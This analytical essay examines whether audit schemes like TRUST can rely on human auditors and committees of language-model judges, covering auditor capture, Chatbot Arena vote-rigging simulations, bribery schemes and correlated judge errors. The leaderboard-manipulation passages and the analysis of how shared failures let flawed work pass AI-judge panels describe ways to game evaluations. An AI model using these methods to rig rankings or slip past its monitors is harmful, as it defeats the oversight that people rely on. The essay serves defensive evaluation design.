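TRUST limits the malicious share of human seats to 10%, and worst-case bounds limit the number of corrupt seats to f. Both treat corruption as a trait that a certain number of people have. Evidence from real audits suggests that the number of corrupt auditors depends heavily on who pays them and whether anybody checks their work.

Human auditors fail in at least four ways. *Captured* auditors give the verdict their payer wants, with or without an outright bribe. *Coordinated* auditors agree in advance how to vote. *Careless* auditors skip the work, and *absent* auditors leave it to a language model. A captured auditor is wrong only about flawed work, so the malicious auditor in TRUST's formula, who always votes wrongly, is a poor description of one.

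### When plants choose their own auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence on capture, from a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

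The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

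To check, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements unannounced. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings (called back-checks) were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors reported readings just under the limit even for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a number was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

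Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. That understates the problem, because only 44% of the back-checks were over the limit. If the back-checks were right, auditors passed at least 65% of violations. (This is approximate, since the back-checked plants weren't a random sample and pollution can change between visits.)

Adding more auditors of this kind wouldn't help much. If five of them voted independently and approval took four votes, a violation would still pass 43% of the time. Their votes probably wouldn't be independent if the same plant paid all five, and if they always voted the same way, a violation would pass 65% of the time.

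### What happened when plants lost the choice

The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system, in which the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

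The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. By the same calculation as before, auditors now passed about 14% of violations. A single auditor under the new contract would therefore let through far fewer violations than a committee of five under the old one.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so better auditors moving into that system can't explain the result. It is hard to say whether a firm whose reports differ in this way belongs in the malicious 10% or the honest 90%.

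The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could get around higher pay with a side payment if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just as accuracy pay began, which is some evidence, though weaker, that this pay had its own effect.

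Treated plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. But some false reporting remained. In the treated group, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

### How few votes can move a leaderboard

Each plant in Gujarat had a single auditor, so coordination wasn't necessary. It matters more when a crowd votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The site ranks models rather than passing or failing them, but it is a good test of whether anonymity protects a vote.

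Hiding the models' names protects the vote less than one might hope. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise a model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. An attacker can keep asking questions until the target model appears, and then vote for it. They simulated this attack on about 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site.

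| Goal | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the 2nd-placed model to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Raise the 5th-placed model to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Raise the 5th-placed model to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise the 129th-placed model to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 322 votes that move a model from fifth to fourth are about 0.02% of the total. A guarantee that at most 10% of votes are malicious would allow more than 500 times that number. The tolerable share of malicious votes depends on how close the contest is, and neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often nearly tied.

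Attackers with access to the existing votes need even fewer. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the most influential votes in a set of 57,477 from the site. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) had already found that deleting 0.003% of votes could do so. These are worst cases, and the overall ranking barely moved when Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered up to 30 votes at random. A few careless voters therefore do little harm compared with a few well-informed malicious ones.

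### What the defences achieve

Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest making each account and each vote more expensive. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, for example, an attacker would need a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. Classifiers for the 18,000 prompts in the table would cost about $40,000, which a company launching a model may still be able to afford.

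The site can also look for odd voting patterns. This catches attackers who vote randomly when their target is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking would expose the second group, but it would also make the leaderboard less accurate.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Chatbot Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also move the target model up or down. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, voting only in matchups that included the target raised it by about four places, while voting in every matchup raised it by about ten.

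Suspending users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. The stronger attacks still gained six or seven places when the site discarded votes that contradicted a model's record. Attackers who mixed in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate to 20% and kept most of their gain.

The operators of Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and said in January 2025 that they knew of no real attempt at manipulation. The simulations therefore measure how easy an attack would be, but don't help estimate how many voters are malicious.

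### A dispute settled by token holders

Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, has a voting system much like TRUST's. When users dispute an outcome, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. DL News reports that the votes stay secret until polling ends and that holders who vote against the majority pay a penalty.

In mid-2025, the token holders had to decide whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit before July. A well-known menswear commentator said he had. Polymarket said that a consensus of credible reporting hadn't confirmed it, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes, each with 93% or 94% of the voting power against a suit. The market settled as "No" on July 8, after $242 million in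 trading.

Critics quoted by DL News said that large token holders could secretly work with bettors to decide ambiguous markets. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied that he had seen no evidence of this. The 93% majority doesn't show who is right, because it could mean that most voters found "No" obvious, that a few people held most of the tokens, or that voters expected others to vote "No" and wanted to avoid the penalty. The percentage is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show how many people voted "No".

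The argument in the suit case was partly about what the question meant, so the case doesn't prove that the verdict was wrong. But bettors keep running into the same problem. In a dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6% of voting power went to "No", although the company had disclosed selling 32 bitcoin in the last days of May.

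An investigator would need to know what token holders had bet to tell whether they voted honestly. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes the voters as anonymous, which makes their bets difficult to find out. An audit that lets anonymous people buy votes would have the same weakness if the audited developer could buy them too.

### When a language model answers for the person

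Some judgements credited to human auditors may come from an AI. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, from their keystrokes and the style of the text, that 33–46% had used a language model. Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI agent built to fill in online surveys passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Auditors paid per item have the same incentive to hand their work to an AI, though neither study looked at audits.

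An auditor who hands the work to a language model won't necessarily make more mistakes, since TRUST assumes that language models make fewer than people do. But it does harm when the organiser is relying on people to check a model. Suppose auditors re-check 300 of a judge model's approvals and report no errors, but the same model did 40% of the checks. People did only 180, so the upper bound on the rate of false approvals is about 1.7% rather than 1%, and the organiser has no way of knowing.

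Calibration can go wrong in a similar way. The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half the items in the calibration set are sound, and 40% of the "human" labels secretly come from the judge's own model, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected pass rate for a half-sound batch is then 54% instead of 50%. If all the labels come from the model, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity are both 1.

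### TRUST's rewards and penalties

The strategic model assumes that auditors do whatever pays best, so it starts with the payment rules. In TRUST, an auditor earns a reward R for a correct vote. After an incorrect vote, the system sometimes *slashes* the auditor, taking an amount P from their deposit. Each human auditor has a reputation between 0 and 1, and a lower reputation makes slashing more likely. After every segment, the reputation becomes 90% of its old value, plus 0.1 if the latest vote was correct.

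If s is the probability of slashing after an incorrect vote, an honest auditor with error rate ε earns on average

(1 − ε) × R − ε × P × s.

Huang and colleagues set R = 6, P = 8 and ε = 0.3, with s at its maximum of 0.5. An honest seat then earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3.0 per segment, while a malicious seat, which always votes incorrectly, loses 8 × 0.5 = 4.0. They first set the minimum of s at 0.2, but raise it to 0.35 because 0.2 does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

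Even if these figures were right, they wouldn't deter an occasional bribe. An auditor with a perfect reputation faces s = 0.35, so an honest vote is worth about 3.4 on average and a deliberately wrong one about −2.8. Including the small loss of reputation, one wrong vote costs the auditor about 6.5, less than they earn from two honest segments.

The larger problem is that the system has no access to the right answer, so it counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. The figures of +3.0 and −4.0 are valid only if the consensus is always right.

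With TRUST's own error rates, a correct vote often earns less than a wrong one. Take a committee of five with equal deposits, where approval needs four votes and each of the other four auditors is right 63% of the time. If the committee's verdict counts as the consensus, an auditor who correctly approves a sound segment agrees with it only when at least three of the others also approve. That happens 53% of the time, so the auditor earns about 1.3 on average (0.53 × 6 − 0.47 × 4). An auditor who wrongly rejects the segment agrees with the verdict 84% of the time and earns 4.4 on average.

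| What the auditor does | Average pay, sound segment | Average pay, flawed segment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly and is right 70% of the time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Always votes wrongly | 4.4 | −2.5 |
| Rejects everything unread | 4.4 | 5.8 |

Rejecting every segment without reading it pays best in both columns and takes no effort. If all five auditors did this, each would earn 6 per segment and no AI system would pass.

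Counting the simple majority as the consensus would help, but not enough. An honest auditor would then earn 3.4 on average, while one who always voted wrongly would still make a profit of 0.7. If 90% of segments were sound, an auditor who approved everything without reading it would earn 4.2.

Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest auditor has less than a 10⁻⁸⁸ chance of losing money over 24 hours. This assumes the auditor judges 60 segments an hour for all 24 hours, which is optimistic for a person.

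### What a coordinated group earns

A group of auditors that controls the verdict is always counted as correct. If four of the five auditors agree to approve a flawed segment, each earns 6, twice the +3.0 stated in the paper for an honest auditor. If the fifth auditor is honest, they reject the segment 70% of the time, which puts them at risk of slashing, and earn 6 only when they mistakenly approve it. On average, they lose 1.0. If this happened often enough, the group's reputations would move towards 1 and the honest auditor's towards 0.3.

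Blocking an approval takes only two of the five seats, so two auditors can reject anything and collect 6 each.

Random selection makes collusion harder. If 10% of a large pool belongs to one group, the group gets at least two of the five seats on a committee about 8% of the time and at least four about 0.05% of the time. But the group can keep its members' reputations high by voting honestly until it gets enough seats on a committee.

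An outsider may be able to create such a group for free. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described a bribe that the attacker pays only if the attack fails. With TRUST's numbers, suppose the attacker promises 11 to anyone who votes for the wrong verdict and ends up in the minority. If the right verdict wins, a wrong voter gets 11 − 4 = 7 on average and a right voter gets 6. If the wrong verdict wins, a wrong voter gets 6 and a right voter loses 4. Voting wrongly pays better in both cases, and if everybody does it, the attacker owes nothing. The attack requires auditors who trust the promise and care only about money.

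### Back-checks, planted items and peer prediction

The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided this problem because it was based on comparing auditors' readings with a new measurement instead of with one another's. Back-checks deter a bribe if the chance of a check times the loss from failing it exceeds the bribe. With back-checks on 20% of items and a loss of 14 (a forgone reward of 6 plus a certain penalty of 8), any bribe above 2.8 is worth taking. To deter a bribe of 1,000, the loss would have to exceed 5,000. The back-checkers also have to be honest, and in Gujarat they came from colleges that never audited these plants for a fee.

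*Planted test items* cost less, because the organiser already knows the answers. TRUST uses them to score people who label training data, but its audit payments don't depend on them. Suppose half the planted items are flawed, so a guesser gets 50% of them wrong and an honest auditor gets 30% wrong. If each mistake costs the auditor 14, careful reading saves an average of 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 per planted item. If only one item in ten is planted, the saving falls to 0.28 per item, and auditors who value the time needed to read an item carefully at more than that will guess.

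Planted items have to look like real ones, and enough of them have to be flawed. Otherwise, an auditor who approved everything would outscore an honest one. Planted items also do little against a targeted bribe, because a developer who pays for the approval of a particular item reveals to the auditor that it isn't a test. An auditor who leaves the work to a language model will also pass easily if the model is good at the task.

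*Peer prediction* pays auditors according to how informative their reports are about other auditors' reports, so it needs no known answers. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a simple version for yes-or-no questions. Two auditors gain 1 point if they agree on an item they both judged, and lose 1 point if their votes on two different items match. The penalty removes the reward for always giving the same answer.

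Suppose half the items are sound and both auditors are right 70% of the time. They agree on a shared item with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and match on different items with probability 0.50, so their average score is the difference, 0.08. Two auditors who approve everything always match in both cases and score 0. This scoring rule fixes the worst flaw in TRUST's payments, but the reward for honesty is small, and it falls to 0.03 if 90% of items are sound.

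Honesty pays best only if each auditor judges several similar items, does better than chance, and makes errors independently of the others, and if auditors have no easier signal to coordinate on. Suppose half the items have an even number of words, and two auditors agree to approve only those. They always match on shared items and match half the time on different ones, so they score 0.50, about six times what honest auditors earn. Two auditors who don't review the items themselves but consult the same language model can score equally well without ever meeting.

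Peer prediction is therefore a reasonable defence against carelessness but a poor one against collusion. Combining it with even a few back-checks seems wiser, because colluding auditors can't make a false answer agree with a new measurement.

### Estimating the malicious share

To justify TRUST's 10% limit, an organiser would need data from people working under the same contract, with similar amounts of money at stake. A pilot in which nobody gains from a false approval would measure the rate of honest mistakes but not the share of people who can be bribed.

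An organiser could adapt the Gujarat design to distinguish capture from carelessness. They would randomly assign the same auditors to items whose developers pay them and items whose developers don't, then back-check both. Extra false passes on the developer-paid items would indicate capture, while errors on both sets would suggest carelessness. Giving some items to several auditors would also show whether their false passes coincide, which affects a committee's error rate.

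Test bribes would measure willingness to cheat more directly, if the law allowed them. If 10% of the pool would accept a given bribe, the chance that 29 randomly chosen auditors all refuse is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the pool would accept. Larger committees improve TRUST's approval rate for sound work only if the malicious share is below 5.7%, and showing that would take 52 refusals in a row. Either result would apply only to bribes of the size offered, so the organiser would have to repeat the test with amounts close to what a false approval is worth to the developer.

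## Do automated judges make independent errors?

TRUST's best figures come from its machine seats. If five language models each err 5% of the time and the quorum is four, they pass a flawed segment with a probability of about 0.00003. That figure assumes that the models err independently, and it can be badly wrong even if nobody is malicious.

### A failure that every seat shares

Keep each model's error rate at 5%, but suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a common-cause failure, such as a misleading phrase that fools every model. All five then approve 2% of flawed segments together. On the other 98%, each errs independently at a rate of 0.03/0.98, or 3.06%, which keeps its total at 5%. The false pass rate is

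0.02 + 0.98 × (5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵) = 0.020004.

This is more than 600 times the independent figure, although no model has become less accurate.

Malicious models would do less damage to this committee than the shared failure does. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being malicious, the false pass rate rises to about 0.002. If an attacker controls two of the five models, a false pass still requires at least two of the three honest models to err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007. The shared failure produces a false pass rate nearly three times as high.

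Adding seats doesn't help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gives the general formula for the probability that all m models are wrong, where π is the rate of shared failures and α₀ is each model's error rate on everything else:

π + (1 − π) × α₀ᵐ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the committee grows, but π does not change. A two-thirds quorum has the same floor, so a committee of 1,000 such models would still pass 2% of flawed segments.

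### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli ran the nine-model panel on three datasets to measure how large the shared part is for real models. Each dataset has 1,000 items, with 100 human labels per item. MNLI and SNLI contain sentence pairs, and the task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better.

For every pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. On MNLI the average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes. If k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

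n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18.

However many models join at this correlation, n can't exceed 1/0.391, or 2.56. The first five models already provide 1.96 votes on average.

Kohli then simulated how accurate the panel would be if each model kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Accuracy if independent |
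|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the panel of nine models was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. The models were right 67.5% of the time on average. Three independent judges with that accuracy would together reach at least 75%, and the panel of nine did worse than that. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the panel slightly more accurate.

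Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they would be if the models' errors were independent. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% expected under independence. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected.

Some of those 51 "errors" are debatable. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the human annotators chose the label that Kohli counts as correct. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli's simulation also allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, and this accounted for only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall. (Items that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people, so shared difficulty could still explain more.)

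People's errors aren't fully independent either. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from each item's 100 labels. The panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The simulated people couldn't copy one another, so their errors were correlated only because people mislabel some items more often than others. The comparison also favours people, because the same annotators supply the "correct" labels. Still, TRUST's assumption of independence looks doubtful for its human seats as well.

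### When every judge accepts the same false claim

Kohli's figures combine all kinds of mistakes. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied mistakes closer to false passes. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset, changed a number or a name in each to make it false, and asked three small open models whether the altered statement was true.

The correlation between the models' misses was 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. Zhou and Lin then looked only at false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected, so that impossible items wouldn't inflate the result. All three judges accepted the same 15.9% of the false numbers, 3.13 times the share expected if their errors were independent, and the same 3.1% of the false names, 18.13 times the expected share.

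The correlations are similar, but the second ratio is almost six times the first because individual judges missed far fewer false names. As errors become rarer, the rate of unanimous misses predicted by assuming independence falls much faster than the actual rate. A bound that assumes independence can therefore be off by a larger factor for good judges than for poor ones.

Using larger models did not prevent shared errors in this study. Of 190 false scientific claims, the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted 10, and a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

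### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that automated judges do not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where guessing would give 13%. Pairs of more accurate models shared wrong answers more often.

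*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accuracy was controlled for. An organiser therefore has to worry about similarity between the judges and the audited system as well as among the judges.

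An audit's false pass rate depends on whether judges err on the same items. Agreement between wrong answers doesn't measure this directly, since two judges who are both wrong on a pass-or-fail item always agree, because there is only one wrong verdict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports evidence on both. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

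A panel can beat its best member even when its judges make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online shopping products, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average error correlation was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge.

### Why the average correlation isn't enough

Panels of judges with identical correlations can have very different error rates, so measuring the correlation and putting the effective number of votes into the formulas for independent votes does not reliably predict a panel's error rate.

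Suppose three judges each err on 10% of items, and any two err together on 4%. The errors of each pair have a correlation of (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33, so the panel has 1.8 effective votes. If the joint errors all fall on the same items, all three judges, and therefore the majority, are wrong on 4% of items. If each pair's joint errors fall on different items, the three are never all wrong at once, but the majority is wrong on 12% of items, compared with 10% for a single judge.

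Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine the rate at which all of them fail. All 67 models in Chen's pool failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed and predicted rates agreed for pairs of models, but the gap between them widened as the pool grew.

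Some of the 17 failures may be faults in the automatic grading. The best model scored only 83.6%, although leading models had scored above 95% on this test by early 2025. Chen's comparison of question formats is therefore more persuasive. On each of 79 science questions, at least one model was right when the models could choose from a list of answers, but they all failed on 10 of them when they had to write their own. A pass-or-fail verdict is more like choosing from a list, since a confused judge can still guess correctly. This offers an organiser little reassurance, because a false pass needs only a quorum of wrong judges, not all of them.

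### Independently written programs

Software engineers debated 40 years ago whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method relied on independent failures, and was meant to make software more reliable, as spare parts do for hardware.

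Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of multiversion programming objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested statistical independence. If errors aren't independent, the versions' failure rates can't simply be multiplied together, though extra versions may still be useful.

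The question has become relevant again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many programs from one specification. If language models write the checking programs in an audit, those programs may share mistakes too, which would make the zero error rate TRUST assigns them harder to defend.

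Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why separate work isn't enough. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Even if the programmers never meet, the probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures. Kohli's simulated people had correlated errors for the same reason.

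Suppose 3% of flawed segments each fool 80% of judges and the rest each fool 2.7%. The average error rate is still 5%, and the correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.36, close to what Kohli measured. The table compares this case with the earlier two, using a two-thirds quorum.

| Seats | False pass rate if errors are independent | With a 2% shared failure | With 3% hard segments |
|---|---|---|---|
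| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 21 | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.020 | 0.029 |

In the last column, adding judges to the committee makes the audit worse. Most judges are wrong about the hard segments, so a larger committee is more likely to approve them, and the false pass rate rises towards 3%.

### Better ways to combine the votes

Kohli tested whether a better voting rule could compensate for dependence between the votes. Weighting the models by accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone each recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Weights based on the correlations recovered 21% on one dataset but lowered accuracy on another.

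*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the shared causes directly. It assumes that a judge's score reflects the answer's true quality plus hidden influences that affect many judges, such as a bias toward long answers, and separates the two by looking for patterns across all the scores. With 11 to 20 small models as judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets and the highest accuracy on five of six others. On toxic comments, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote. The largest reduction in error, 26.8%, is also relative to a majority vote. Averaging the scores on that dataset would have achieved most of that reduction, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the error from averaging.

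By default, CARE takes the strongest pattern that the judges share as its measure of quality. If all the judges reward length more consistently than correctness, CARE could measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human ratings. *VoirDire* (2026) deliberately changes irrelevant features of an answer, measures which judges' scores move together, and gives those movements less weight.

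Dependence can even be useful if the organiser knows its form. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which each vote on its own is no better than a coin toss, but the judges vote as a block on one class of items and split on the other. A rule that assumes independence does no better than chance however many judges vote, while a rule based on the size of the majority, whichever way it went, becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

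None of this removes the floor in the opening example. If all five models approve a flawed segment, their votes are identical to five correct approvals of a sound one, so a rule that uses only those votes cannot distinguish the two segments.

### Models from different families

Choosing models from different developers helps a little. This is the most common advice, and version 0.1 of TRUST also recommends it. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If all 21 judges had come from different families, a correlation of 0.34 would have given them 2.7 effective votes instead of 2.6.

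Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

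p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The study tested 15 open models using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Roughly half of the shared error in the study's data came from the first term, which diversity doesn't change.

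That result may not carry over to more accurate judges. For two judges with 5% error, the first term, which is the shared error rate if their errors were independent, is only 0.25%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts their shared error rate by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is still about six times the independent rate. Diversity therefore seems worth having among good judges of similar quality, as long as nobody treats their errors as independent.

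### Better evidence and different tools

Giving judges a trusted reference has worked much better. When Zhou and Lin gave one to the same three models, the unanimous misses disappeared for both changed numbers and changed names. That test is fairly easy, because the reference directly contradicts the edit. On the 190 false scientific claims, unanimous misses fell from 10 to none when the judges could read the relevant abstract. Individual misses remained correlated, though less so (0.108), and zero out of 190 is still compatible with a true rate of unanimous misses of up to 1.6%.

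Real audits rarely have a trusted reference for every item. When the judges were given passages from a basic keyword search instead, at most two of the 190 false claims got past all three, but the panel accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 60%. The panel also wrongly accepted more self-contradictory claims with references (13.8%) than without them (1.3%), perhaps because the judges compared the claim with the reference and stopped checking the claim's logic.

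All three judges in these tests read the same reference, so the tests show the value of better evidence but not the value of giving each judge different evidence. A mistake in the reference would be a common cause of error. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory of shared difficulty to program versions developed by different methods. The extra term becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which is negative if what is hard for one method tends to be easy for the other. Two judges that differed in this way would fail together less often than two independent judges.

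In an audit, one judge might read a program's code while another runs it on test inputs. This seems more promising than adding another model that reads the same text with the same instructions. Asking for more reasoning isn't a substitute, since the nine models' correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 when Kohli had them reason step by step.

### Inequalities for dependent votes

Error rates can be bounded without assuming independence, but the bounds are much weaker. On the committee of five, the average number of wrong votes on a flawed segment is 0.25. By Markov's inequality, the chance of four or more wrong votes is at most 0.25/4, or 6.3%, however the judges' errors depend on one another.

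Knowing the correlation improves this only slightly. At a correlation of 0.39, the share of wrong votes has a variance of 0.0475 × (1 + 4 × 0.39)/5, or 0.0243. A false pass requires that share to be at least 0.75 above its average of 0.05. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the probability of this to 0.0243/(0.0243 + 0.75²), or 4.1%. This bound is above the 2% in the common-cause example, but it is more than 1,000 times the figure for independent errors.

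In 2004, Svante Janson published a version of Hoeffding's inequality for partly dependent quantities. Suppose nine judges come from three families, and only judges in the same family can influence one another's errors. Janson's version divides the exponent in Hoeffding's bound by three, as if there were only three judges. If each judge errs 5% of the time, the bound on the probability of a wrong majority rises from 2.6% to 30%. Markov's inequality gives 9% without assuming anything about the families. If errors are correlated across families, as Kohli found, Janson's bound is weaker still.

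Putting the effective number of votes into Hoeffding's formula doesn't give a valid bound, because the result can be far below the real error rate. Suppose 1,000 judges, each with a 5% error rate, all fail together on one item in 1,000 and otherwise err independently. Their correlation is only 0.019, so they have about 50 effective votes. With 50 votes, Hoeffding's formula gives a chance of a wrong majority of about one in 600 million, but the real chance is at least one in 1,000.

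### Measuring shared errors on the audited task

The organiser can avoid most of this theory by testing the whole committee. The test needs flawed items that come from the audited task, are new to the judges and have labels the organiser trusts. The organiser runs every judge on each item and counts how often a quorum wrongly approves. The organiser separately counts how often the committee wrongly fails sound items.

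As with re-checked approvals, a committee that passes none of 300 randomly chosen flawed items has a false pass rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it passes six, the limit is about 3.9%. These limits hold however the judges' errors depend on one another. A committee with the 2% shared failure would have less than a 0.3% chance of passing none of the 300, so this test would almost certainly reveal the problem.

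Confirming the figure of 0.00003 would require testing about 100,000 flawed items without a single false pass, which isn't realistic. Butler and Finelli made the same argument about software for aircraft and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the informal arguments for independence aren't strong enough either.

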